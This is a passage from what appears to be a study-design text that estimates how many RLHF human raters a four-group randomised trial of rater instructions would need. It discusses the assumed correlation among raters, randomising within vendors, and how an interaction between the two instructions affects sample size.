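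Those 50 labels include only comparisons in which the favoured response is worse. With 50 mirror versions and ten repeated items added, each rater would make about 110 choices. Collecting more labels from each person would only slightly reduce the number of raters needed. With 200 relevant labels each, the trial would still need about 129 raters per group, and even unlimited labels would not bring the number below about 118.

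The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. A value of 0.02 would reduce the requirement to about 93 raters per group, and 0.10 would raise it to about 277. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to raters who share working conditions, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. A small pilot could estimate it. Researchers should randomise individuals within each vendor rather than whole vendors, so that shared conditions affect all four groups alike. Raters in different groups would need separate chat rooms, or they might tell each other about the instructions.

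Four groups of 162 make 648 raters. If the two instructions don't affect each other, half as many would be enough, because the researchers could compare everyone who received a given instruction with everyone who didn't. But one instruction might well weaken or strengthen the other, for example if raters who already expect a review ignore a message about importance. Detecting a four-point change in one instruction's effect would take about 324 raters per group.
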